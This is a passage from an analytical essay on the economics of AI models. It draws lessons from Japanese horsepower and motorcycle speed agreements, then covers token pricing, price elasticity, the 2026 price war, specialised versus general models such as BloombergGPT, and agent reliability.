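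There seems to have been no inspector and no penalty. The limit applied to the horsepower figure in the brochure, which any rival could read, but checking the engine's actual power meant testing the car on a dynamometer. Nissan sold its R34 Skyline GT-R as a 276-horsepower car, but tests generally found 330 to 340, according to Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?*. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* reports that Subaru exceeded the limit more openly, with a limited-edition Impreza that had 296.

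The agreement probably lasted longer because it was easy to evade. A company could keep improving its engines without being the first to break the agreement in public, and enthusiasts would still find out. According to a post on a car owners' forum, *Gentleman's agreement removed*, the carmakers had planned to keep the limit for only three years, but extended it when the economy weakened because it held down costs. The post also notes that the minivans and small cars then in fashion had far less than 280 horsepower. An anonymous post is weak evidence, though both explanations are plausible.

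Foreign carmakers had never joined the agreement, and by the early 2000s European and American companies were selling much more powerful cars. The safety argument had weakened too. According to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*, the association's chairman, Itaru Koeda, said in July 2004 that it had found no relationship between speed and road deaths, and called for an end to the agreement. That October Honda (2004) announced a Legend saloon with 300 metric horsepower, and others soon followed. The agreement had limited advertised horsepower for about 15 years, but engineers had kept building more powerful engines.

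### The motorcycle speed limit

Motorcycle makers chose a measure that was harder to fake. In 1999 Suzuki released the Hayabusa, which reached 194 miles an hour (312 kilometres an hour) in a magazine test, compared with about 177 miles an hour for the previous record holders. *Speed Bleed* (Edwards, 2000) describes a promotional video in which a Hayabusa overtook two fast cars on a German autobahn. The cars were travelling at 250 kilometres an hour, the limit most European carmakers had voluntarily accepted. The motorcycle was going about 50 kilometres an hour faster, and some European politicians were furious.

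That October, BMW officials flew to Japan and warned that governments might limit fast motorcycles or ban them. They proposed a voluntary maximum of 300 kilometres an hour. The limit would have had little effect on BMW, which made only one motorcycle with at least 100 horsepower. At a meeting in Bologna in December, Japanese and European manufacturers agreed to "freeze and reduce" top speeds and to stop competing on speed in their marketing. From 2001, no standard motorcycle was to exceed 299 kilometres an hour. The manufacturers also promised to consider a further reduction, perhaps to 250, but this does not seem to have happened.

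Kawasaki lost the most from the agreement. It was about to launch the ZX-12R, which could reportedly reach 197 miles an hour. Although the agreement had no legal force, the company cancelled the launch event and replaced the engine's control computer, which lowered the motorcycle's top speed by about 10 miles an hour.

Motoring magazines routinely measured top speeds and published the results, so a company that broke the agreement could expect the breach to become public within weeks. Owners could still get round the limit. Edwards expected tuners to reprogram the new computers soon, and enthusiasts went on racing modified machines. The agreement also left manufacturers free to keep making engines more powerful. When Suzuki redesigned the Hayabusa for 2008, it raised the engine's output by about 12 per cent while keeping the limit on top speed.

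Jalopnik's *The History Of The Gentlemen's Agreement That Capped Motorcycle Speed* attributes the agreement's decline to the fading threat of regulation. In 2007 the Italian company MV Agusta, which was not in the original group, named a motorcycle after its claimed top speed of 312 kilometres an hour. By 2010 testers had taken one of BMW's own motorcycles to 303. Some manufacturers now fit speedometers that show dashes above 299 while the motorcycle keeps accelerating.

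Both agreements began when companies feared that governments would act if they did not. Keeping them was fairly cheap, because hardly any customer could legally use what the companies gave up. A Japanese driver had no lawful use for 330 horsepower on a road with a 62 mph limit, and few riders anywhere could legally travel at 300 kilometres an hour. A limit on general capability would be much more expensive for AI developers, because their customers can use the extra capability and will pay for it. Developers could also easily copy Nissan by improving their models and understating their scores.

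## Do buyers of AI pay for the best model or the cheapest adequate one?

Businesses that build AI into their own software usually rent it. Their programs send text to a model over the internet, and the company that runs the model charges per million tokens of input and output. Switching models can be as simple as editing one line of code, so customers can easily stop paying for the best one. If most of them settled for a cheap model that was good enough, the developer of the next frontier model could, like the makers of Concorde, beat every rival on the headline measure but have too few buyers to pay for the product.

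### What businesses bought in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies the market for AI models using records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single account. Its records cover prices since July 2023 and daily use since January 2025. The Azure records show which models each business customer used from July 2023 to June 2025. The paper compares models using an index from Artificial Analysis that combines eight tests, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

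Over two years, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about a thousand. Yet the average price customers paid in 2025 stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because customers kept switching to better models. The median token came from a model that scored 0.30 in January and from one that scored 0.44 in December.

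Few customers bought the best models. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7, but about nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less. Models used for programming scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. People who use AI to translate may already have what they need, like the patients who saw no reason to pay for purer insulin. Prices varied even more, from an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) to $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Legal mistakes can be expensive, so customers evidently don't always pay more for work where errors matter more.

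Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so many hosts compete on price. Demirer and colleagues found that an open-weight model cost 87 per cent less than a closed one with the same index score, a figure they round to 90. Most customers still chose closed models. The study's introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30 per cent, but its weekly figures show the share rising from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then falling back to 25 per cent by December. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts the share at about a third in late 2025. Customers may choose closed models for qualities that the tests miss, or because they worry about privacy and support.

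Customers also rarely mixed models. On Azure, more than half used only one in a given month, and most of the rest used a single model for over 90 per cent of their work.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, uses only the OpenRouter data and repeats the thousandfold fall in price and the 90 per cent discount. In a passage that the blogger asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the economists compare the market to those for personal computers and smartphones, where progress also benefited buyers mostly through better products.

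### Does halving the price raise spending?

A developer that halves its price loses revenue unless customers then use at least twice as many tokens. Demirer and colleagues estimated how use responds to price by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, so differences in model quality could not explain why customers preferred one host. They found a price elasticity of 1.11, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raises use by about 1.11 per cent.

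Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens at $1 per million, and the price falls to 50 cents. With an elasticity of 1.1, use rises by a factor of 2^1.1, or about 2.14. Customers now buy 214 million tokens, but their spending rises by only 7 per cent, from $100 to $107.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. Halving the price would reduce spending by about a fifth at the bottom of that range and raise it by about 40 per cent at the top. The table shows what other estimates from OpenRouter data would imply.

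| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Change in use if the price halves | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05 to 0.07 | +4% to +5% | −48% |
| Open-weight models, ignoring differences in quality (Demirer and colleagues) | 0.55 | +46% | −27% |
| Hosts of the same model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.08 | +111% | +6% |
| Hosts of the same model, adjusting for differences between hosts (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11 | +116% | +8% |

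The first two figures are probably too low. Good models tend to be both expensive and popular, so a comparison that doesn't control for quality makes customers look indifferent to price.

The last two estimates are too high for the market as a whole, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens at the same price, and one cuts its price by 10 per cent. It sells 11 million more tokens, 8 million of which its rival would have sold. The elasticity for that host is about 1.1. But total use has risen by only 1.5 per cent while the average price has fallen by just over 5 per cent, so the elasticity for the two together is about 0.3. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which makes customers seem more sensitive to price than they are.

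Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that a price cut raises total spending in the short run, but they leave open what happens later. If the price of AI halves overnight, a company that uses it to summarise 10,000 customer calls a day will still have 10,000 calls the next day, so its bill will halve. A year later it may have built a system that checks every call against the customer's history and drafts a reply, which could use twenty times as many tokens. The estimate relies on day-to-day differences in price, so it would miss most of that growth.

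### The price war of 2026

In spring 2026, "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, was in fashion. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to models from many developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that the average price per token on the gateway rose by almost 20 per cent in May.

By June, customers were complaining about their bills. Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) reported that large companies and start-ups were turning to cheaper models, some of them Chinese. The News International's *OpenAI may cut prices before Anthropic does, report says* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering steep price cuts to win back business customers from Anthropic.

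Customers also began to use routing, which means sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Suppose a company makes 100 requests, and the expensive model costs $1 per request while the cheap one costs 10 cents. If 80 of the requests are easy, routing reduces the bill from $100 to $28. The expensive model's developer still receives $20, or 71 per cent of the new bill, but its revenue from that customer has fallen by 80 per cent. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes routing as a standard feature of coding tools and other business software.

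Buyers sent much of their easy work to Chinese open-weight models. In mid-July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that these models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* put Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter at about 58 per cent, three times the January figure.

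The American developers responded with price cuts, listed in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80 per cent. OpenAI's own chart suggests that without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In August Anthropic made a temporary discount on Claude Sonnet 5 permanent, and OpenAI cut the price of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol by about 20 per cent for three months. Both companies released cheaper new models on 22 September.

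List prices can be misleading because an AI agent that writes software resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. AI developers charge much less for this repeated text, known as cached input, because the model has already processed it. The last column below shows the bill for a hypothetical coding job with 97 million cached tokens, 2 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

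| Model | Announced in 2026 | New input (per million) | Output (per million) | Cached input (per million) | Bill for the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5 | $30 | $0.50 | $89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $167 |
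| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $47 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $24 |

Anthropic did not change Fable's prices for new input and output between versions 5 and 5.1, yet the job became 44 per cent cheaper. Woolf estimates a saving of 70 to 75 per cent, but the saving would be that large only if cached input made up nearly all of the bill, not just nearly all of the tokens.

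Woolf judges GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had announced 26 days earlier at five times the price for new input and output. He considers Claude Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.1, which was three weeks old. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 takes less computing to run than Opus 5, so at least some of the price cuts probably reflect lower costs and may not have reduced profit margins.

### Did cheaper tokens raise spending?

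On the day of the September releases, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that lower prices were dramatically increasing use. Citadel Securities had told clients that overall spending on AI was rising as tokens became cheaper. Morgan Stanley expected competition from Chinese developers to increase total demand for computing by bringing in new customers.

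Mills connects these claims with the Jevons paradox, which she describes as consumption rising when technology makes a resource cheaper. But people buy more of almost anything when its price falls. Demirer and colleagues test a stronger version, in which use grows so much that total spending rises too.

Total spending on Vercel's gateway rose even as the average price per token fell to 43 per cent of its April level, according to Vercel figures that Woolf reproduces, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. It is less clear that lower prices caused the growth. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that token use grew by 59 per cent and spending by 37 per cent in July. Vercel also calculated that the average price would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. The average fell because customers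 gave more of their work to cheap models, so a price cut cannot explain most of July's growth. If it could, the figures would imply a price elasticity of about 3.

Companies were also finding new uses for AI, and new models could do more than old ones. The banks may be right about the long run even if Demirer and colleagues are right about the short run. But if the new money goes to cheap models, total spending on computing could grow while the company with the best model earns less.

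### Who gets the money

Open-weight models now handle more tokens than closed models on the OpenRouter marketplace. The investor Tunguz put their share at 69 per cent in June 2026, counting only models identified in the data as open or closed. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens (53 per cent) in the week ending 22 November.

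OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu estimate that its data cover about 2 per cent of the tokens used worldwide each month. Its customers are mostly app developers, many at young companies, and in 2025 more than half of the use of open-weight models on OpenRouter was for role-play and storytelling. A large bank that buys directly from OpenAI would not appear in OpenRouter's data.

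Token counts also hide where the money goes. The table shows Vercel's figures for July, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price compared with gateway average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% | 65% | 2.2 times |
| Four open-weight developers | 36% | 9% | 0.24 times |
| All others | 34% | 26% | 0.77 times |

Anthropic earned about nine times as much per token as the open-weight developers. A developer can have a high share of spending without earning more than before, as the routing example shows, but Anthropic's revenue on the gateway did grow. Its share of spending rose from 61 to 65 per cent in a month when total spending grew by 37 per cent, which implies that customers spent about 46 per cent more on its models than in June. Its average price per token barely changed, so nearly all of the increase came from extra use.

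Even among open-weight models, customers spent more on the better ones. Open-weight models' share of spending stayed below 4 per cent from April to June, although their share of tokens nearly tripled. Their share of spending then more than doubled in July because customers adopted two new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, that cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Vercel concludes that customers first decide how good a model they need for a task and then look for a good price among models of that quality.

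These figures are a limited test of Anthropic's revenue. Vercel values every request at the list price and leaves out discounts, which can be large for big customers. The data also cover only one gateway, as Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cautions, and the July figures predate most of the price cuts on expensive models. A little evidence suggests that Anthropic still felt able to charge a premium after those cuts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report in The Information that Anthropic was ending large customers' discounts once they reached the usage limit in their contracts, while OpenAI was cutting prices to catch up.

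### GPT-4.5 and Concorde

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, and charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. The company warned at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers. In April it released GPT-4.1, which did about as well as GPT-4.5 on many tasks for $2 and $8, and in July it stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers.

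GPT-4.5 looks a lot like Concorde. Concorde would have cost Pan Am about six times as much per seat as a 747, and most passengers did not value the extra speed enough to pay for it. GPT-4.5 was also large and impressive, but it cost many times more than the ordinary model and lasted less than five months.

But Concorde was still the fastest airliner when it retired, whereas a cheaper model had already beaten GPT-4.5 on several tests before GPT-4.5 was released. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4.5 scored about 37 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the company's small reasoning model o3-mini scored about 87 per cent. Customers who rejected GPT-4.5 could therefore get more capability for less money on many tasks. OpenAI could also use the same chips to run other models, while airlines had no other use for a Concorde.

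Expensive models later came back at lower prices. Claude Fable 5 cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.5 for input and a third as much for output. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend it for three weeks, but after it returned on 1 July it quickly grew to 13 per cent of spending on Vercel's gateway. Some models do serve a small luxury market, as Concorde did. Aubakirova and colleagues list GPT-5 Pro at about $35 per million tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about $2. Customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly 3,000 times as much, though GPT-5 Pro was still new.

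### Is the next frontier model still worth building?

Cheap models reduce the return on a frontier model mainly by shortening the time its developer can charge extra for it. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month more than the developer's existing models would. It pays for itself in eight months. If a rival matches it at a low price after three months, the model has earned only $1.5 billion extra, and the developer has lost $2.5 billion.

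In September 2026 the period seemed to be about three or four weeks, but OpenAI and Anthropic were undercutting their own models, which is much less damaging than losing customers to a rival. A developer can use what it learned from the expensive model to build the cheap one, sometimes by training a small model on a large one's outputs (distillation). The large model may then be worth its cost even if few customers pay for it directly.

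The first model able to do a difficult job can also keep its customers longer. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Claude Sonnet 4 that May, were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among people who started later. They attribute this to customers building such a model into their software, which makes replacing it take work. Customers may be less loyal now, since three-quarters of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July 2026.

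So far, demand for cheap AI has probably reduced the return on each frontier model without making it a bad investment. That demand may even speed up the race to build more capable models. A developer that can no longer charge a premium for its best model can accept a lower price or release a better model, and releasing a better one pays well as long as customers keep finding harder work for it.

That could change if programming customers become content with weaker models, as many translation customers seem to be. Coding agents were the largest use of Vercel's gateway in July, and Anthropic collected more than 80 per cent of the money spent on them, but DeepSeek already handled nearly a third of the tokens. If the remaining customers decided that a cheap model wrote software well enough, most of the premium on the best models would disappear.

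## Could specialised systems replace general ones?

Most of the cheap models that customers adopted in 2026 are still general. A company that needs a model for one job, such as reading insurance claims, could go further and use one that does nothing else. If enough customers did this, developers would have less reason to keep widening the range of tasks their models can do.

### The case for specialisation

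In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited job. He observes that people value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. When someone wants a new service, AI systems that specialise in development can help to build it, so nobody needs one system that does everything.

Drexler's evidence came from engineering practice and the AI research of the time. Researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games, so he saw little reason to train one system both to drive and to make witty conversation. He also expected separate components to be more robust. A system that learned only on roads would rarely see a child chase a ball, but a component that predicts human behaviour could learn about it from playgrounds.

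Large language models have since weakened the technical part of this argument, because one model can now translate, summarise and write programs. Drexler's services would also be just as general when taken together. He notes that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means in effect the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". His proposal would change how developers organise general capability without reducing it.

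*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) are already good enough for most of the calls an AI agent makes to a language model. An agent makes many such calls during a task, and most are for repetitive work, such as pulling a date out of an email or filling in a form. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also retrain a small model overnight, for example to make it always answer in the format the rest of the software requires.

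"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that small specialised models could reliably handle 40 per cent of the language model calls in an agent called Open Operator, 60 per cent in MetaGPT and 70 per cent in Cradle. The researchers based these estimates on their judgement of how each agent works and did not test them by swapping in small models.

They also concede that a specialised model may spend much of its time idle. Suppose a shared general model keeps its chips busy 60 per cent of the time, and a company's private model does so 5 per cent of the time. The private model then needs 12 times as much chip time for each hour of useful work, which would wipe out a tenfold saving and reduce a thirtyfold saving to 2.5-fold.

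Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for specialisation on more theoretical grounds in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every possible problem. They add that resources are finite, and that training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, a problem called negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match it.

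The theorem supports a weaker claim than this because it covers every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people pay for overlap a great deal. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help. The argument about finite resources also assumes that both developers have similar budgets. If one developer spends $3 million on a finance model and another spends 5 per cent of a $300 million general model budget on finance, the general model gets $15 million of financial training.

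One proposed goal for AI developers is a system that can quickly learn any useful task, but this is already close to what most people mean by general AI.

### What breadth is good for

Skills learned on one task often help with another. To work out a company's profit growth, for example, a model has to read a table, do arithmetic and understand the question. It can learn all three skills from text that has nothing to do with finance.

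A general model also spreads its training cost over more uses. A $1 billion general model that answers 10 trillion requests has a training cost of a hundredth of a cent per request, while a $500,000 specialised model that answers 10 million has a training cost of 5 cents per request. Drexler similarly notes that self-driving cars can share training costs and learn from the whole fleet's experience. He uses this point to support his services model, but it seems to favour general models at least as much, since they have the most users.

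A narrow model handles unusual cases less well than a general one. Suppose an insurer's specialised model costs one cent less per claim than a general model but mishandles one more claim in every thousand. If each mistake costs $20 to fix, the extra mistakes cost two cents per claim, twice the saving.

### What happened to BloombergGPT

The best-known attempt to build a large specialised language model came from Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters. Slightly more than half of its training text was financial, drawn from Bloomberg's archives, and the rest was general. Training took about 53 days on 512 GPUs. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million, which seems to cover only the computing.

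BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public tests of financial language. The best of three general models averaged 54.4, despite having more than three times as many parameters. But OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the same kinds of task and compared it with small models that other researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of a single task. The first row below shows the percentage of correct answers, and the others show F1 scores, which penalise both missed answers and wrong ones.

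| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a series of questions about company finances | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Judging whether a news sentence is good or bad for investors | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the attitude of a text towards a particular subject | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

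GPT-4's average on the five tasks is about 79. It did best on tasks that required reasoning, and scored below BloombergGPT only at finding names. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions. The older general models did about as badly as BloombergGPT at judging news sentences, so financial training probably didn't cause BloombergGPT's poor result.

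The small models did very well on the last two tasks, but the last row shows how heavily a narrow model's performance can depend on its training data. The name-finder scored 82.7 after training on financial agreements much like those in the test. When researchers trained the same kind of model on general text instead, it scored 17.2.

Bloomberg seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*, Wayne Barlow, who runs the company's terminal products, says that BloombergGPT was a research model and that no Bloomberg product uses it. The products use a mix of commercial models, open-weight models and small custom models that Bloomberg builds itself.

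### Do newer specialised models do better?

Most recent comparisons also favour general models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found that four science models averaged 25.0 per cent on a test of scientific reasoning from real experiments, compared with 37.3 per cent for 24 general models. *RealFin* (2026) found that finance models did worst overall on questions from accounting and investment exams. *ELBench* (2026) tested two of the strongest education models and found that general models had matched or passed them within months through ordinary updates.

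These comparisons mix models of different sizes and ages, so comparing a specialised model with a general one from the same family is more informative. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with a medical version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. *MedMeta* (2026) tested Google's Gemma and its medical version, MedGemma, on writing the conclusions of reviews of medical research. MedGemma did better without the source material, but its advantage largely disappeared when both models were given it. For that kind of work, a hospital might gain more from a good search system than from a medical model.

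Other evidence favours specialised models. *FEVO* (2025) presents a finance model with 32 billion parameters that beat much larger general models, including DeepSeek-R1, on most of its financial tests. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) describes another finance model that led on financial tests without losing its general reasoning ability. However, both teams tested their own models, and general models have improved a lot since. Both also started from a general open-weight model and trained it further, so they relied on somebody else's investment in general capability.

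Better training methods could help specialised models a little. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, found that mixing specialised text into a model's early training works better than saving it all for the end. In tests on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs, this reduced the early training needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of up to 1.75. But BloombergGPT already mixed general and specialised text in this way, and it still fell behind GPT-4.

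### When a specialised model pays for itself

Even a specialised model that is no better than a general one may be worth building if it is cheaper to run. The number of calls it takes to recover the cost is:

calls needed = cost of building ÷ (price of a general call − cost of a specialised call)

Suppose a specialised model costs $500,000 to build and 0.1 cents per call to run, while a general model costs 1.1 cents per call. Each call saves one cent, so the specialised model pays for itself after 50 million calls. If the price of the general model then falls to 0.11 cents, each call saves only a hundredth of a cent, and breaking even takes 5 billion calls. At a million calls a day, the time to break even grows from 50 days to nearly 14 years.

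| Cost of building | Calls needed if a general call costs 1.1 cents | Calls needed if it costs 0.11 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (light fine-tuning) | 500,000 | 50 million |
| $500,000 | 50 million | 5 billion |
| $2.67 million (BloombergGPT's estimated training cost) | 267 million | 26.7 billion |

A tenfold price fall is realistic. The price of GPT-4's level of performance fell a thousandfold over two years, which is tenfold every eight months if the decline was steady. At that rate, a general model that starts at 1.1 cents becomes as cheap as the specialised one after about 250 days. A company would need about 630,000 calls a day to recover its $500,000 from the savings made by then. If the specialised model's running costs fell just as fast, the company would still need about 480,000.

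A specialised model's main competitor is often a cheap general one. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a hard test of financial research, found that the general open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best models at less than a quarter of the cost.

Light fine-tuning looks much better in the table than building a model from scratch. It is probably worthwhile for many ordinary business tasks if the company already has a good general model to start from.

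### How large models produce small ones

Companies often use a larger model to generate the examples for fine-tuning a smaller one, a process called distillation. For example, an insurer that wants a small model to extract the date, policy number and type of damage from claim letters could fine-tune it on examples generated by a larger model.

1. The insurer runs 50,000 old letters through an expensive general model. At 1.1 cents each, this costs $550.
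2. Staff remove personal details, check a sample of the answers and throw out the bad ones.
3. Engineers train a small model to give the same answer as the large one for each letter.
4. They test it on letters that it has not seen, then let it take over the work.
5. They collect the letters it gets wrong and use them in the next round of training.

The Nvidia paper recommends a similar process for agents and suggests that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. It recommends first grouping an agent's past calls by type, so that engineers can see which tasks are common enough to justify their own model. The small model learns only what the examples cover, and it may copy the large model's mistakes.

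Routing sends tasks that a small model can't do to a more capable one. A separate program can sort requests before they reach any model, or the small model can pass on tasks when needed. Ifeng Tech's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026) describes how the legal AI company Harvey uses the second method. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 does routine work and has a tool for judging whether a task is too hard. If it is, GLM-5.2 passes the task to Claude Fable 5. The coding company Cursor tried a mixture of models on a larger job, building a web browser from scratch. Using its own model with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1,339, compared with just over $10,000 using only GPT-5.5.

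These savings depend on the cheap model identifying the tasks it can't do. If 20 of 100 legal questions are hard and the model sends only 15 of them to a larger model, a client may get five bad answers that look like the others. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models for most of an agent's work but large ones for safety-critical judgements and other especially hard cases.

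The insurer's small model and Harvey's cheap one both depend on a more capable general model, either for training examples or for help with hard cases. If frontier developers stopped improving their models, other companies could keep distilling the existing ones for years, but the small models would eventually have no better answers to copy.

Even systems that divide work among specialists, much as Drexler imagined, often run on one general model. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built teams of agents that bid against each other for the right to take the next step. Every agent in a team was the same model with different written instructions. A team whose members could each use only one tool scored 60 per cent on a test of financial research, compared with 45 per cent for a single agent with all the tools. The advantage was less clear in mathematics, where a team scored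 57.0 per cent in its best run but averaged 43.9, compared with 51.9 for the model working alone.

### Proteins and hurricanes

Specialised systems have done best in some parts of science. In 2020, AlphaFold made protein structure prediction much more accurate, which Goldfeder and colleagues attribute to designing and training it for that one problem. It learned from a public archive of roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Researchers could score its predictions against newly measured structures, and biologists had millions of proteins they wanted it to work on.

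Hurricane forecasting is a more recent example. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's weather model predicted the paths of storms more accurately than the leading traditional models, which calculate the physics of the atmosphere. Weather agencies have decades of records to train AI models on, they need new forecasts several times a day, and they can check each forecast against the storm's actual path within a week.

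Protein modelling and weather forecasting both have plentiful data, a clear score and many uses for the result. *ELBench* argues that specialisation has lasted best where answers are easy to check, as in competition mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis. But easy checking can't be enough to protect a specialised system, because frontier developers use the same kind of feedback to train general models, which now lead in mathematics and programming. Proteins and weather probably differ because their data are mostly measurements. Training on millions of books gives a model a lot of information about hurricanes, but this is little help in calculating how the wind will change over the next six hours.

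A general model also has little need to learn such a skill, since it can run the specialised system as a tool. A researcher could ask a language model to choose a protein, run AlphaFold on it and explain the result. This makes both systems more useful.

### Where the line is likely to settle

Separate specialised systems will probably remain in use in fields like these, where the work is calculation on large sets of measurements. For work with language, the specialised models that remain in use will mostly be small, cheap adaptations of general ones, doing the same task hundreds of thousands of times a day. General models will probably still be used for work that is varied, unusual or too infrequent to justify its own model. Some customers may also choose narrow tools for legal reasons, even when a general model is cheaper.

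Dividing work between small specialised models and large general ones could move most calls to the specialised models without redirecting frontier research, because the small models would still need large ones to learn from. The bigger risk to frontier developers is that they might earn too little from the remaining work to pay for the next large model.

The balance also depends on how fast general models improve. Specialised chips became worthwhile for more buyers when general processors began improving more slowly, and the same should happen with AI models. If the price of a call to a general model stayed at 1.1 cents for five years, a company making only 30,000 calls a day could recover its $500,000. Specialisation is therefore more likely to follow a slowdown in general AI than to cause one.

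## Could demand for reliability, backed by courts and insurers, outweigh demand for generality?

Companies that keep using general models could still push developers toward reliability by withholding important work until the models make fewer mistakes. A bank needs the same task done correctly every time, and it needs to know when something has gone wrong. It may care little whether its model can also solve olympiad problems. Courts and insurers could add to that pressure by making mistakes more expensive.

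### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Suppose two AI agents each process 80 out of 100 invoices correctly. The first always gets typed invoices right and always fails on the 20 handwritten ones. The second has an 80 per cent chance of getting each invoice right. A company can give the handwritten invoices to its staff and let the first agent process the rest unchecked, but it has to check everything the second agent does.

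Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score they call outcome consistency:

consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent gets it right half the time. The first agent scores 1 overall and the second scores 0.36. If the second agent tries every invoice five times, it will get nearly all of them right at least once, but only a third right all five times.

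Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and each one succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

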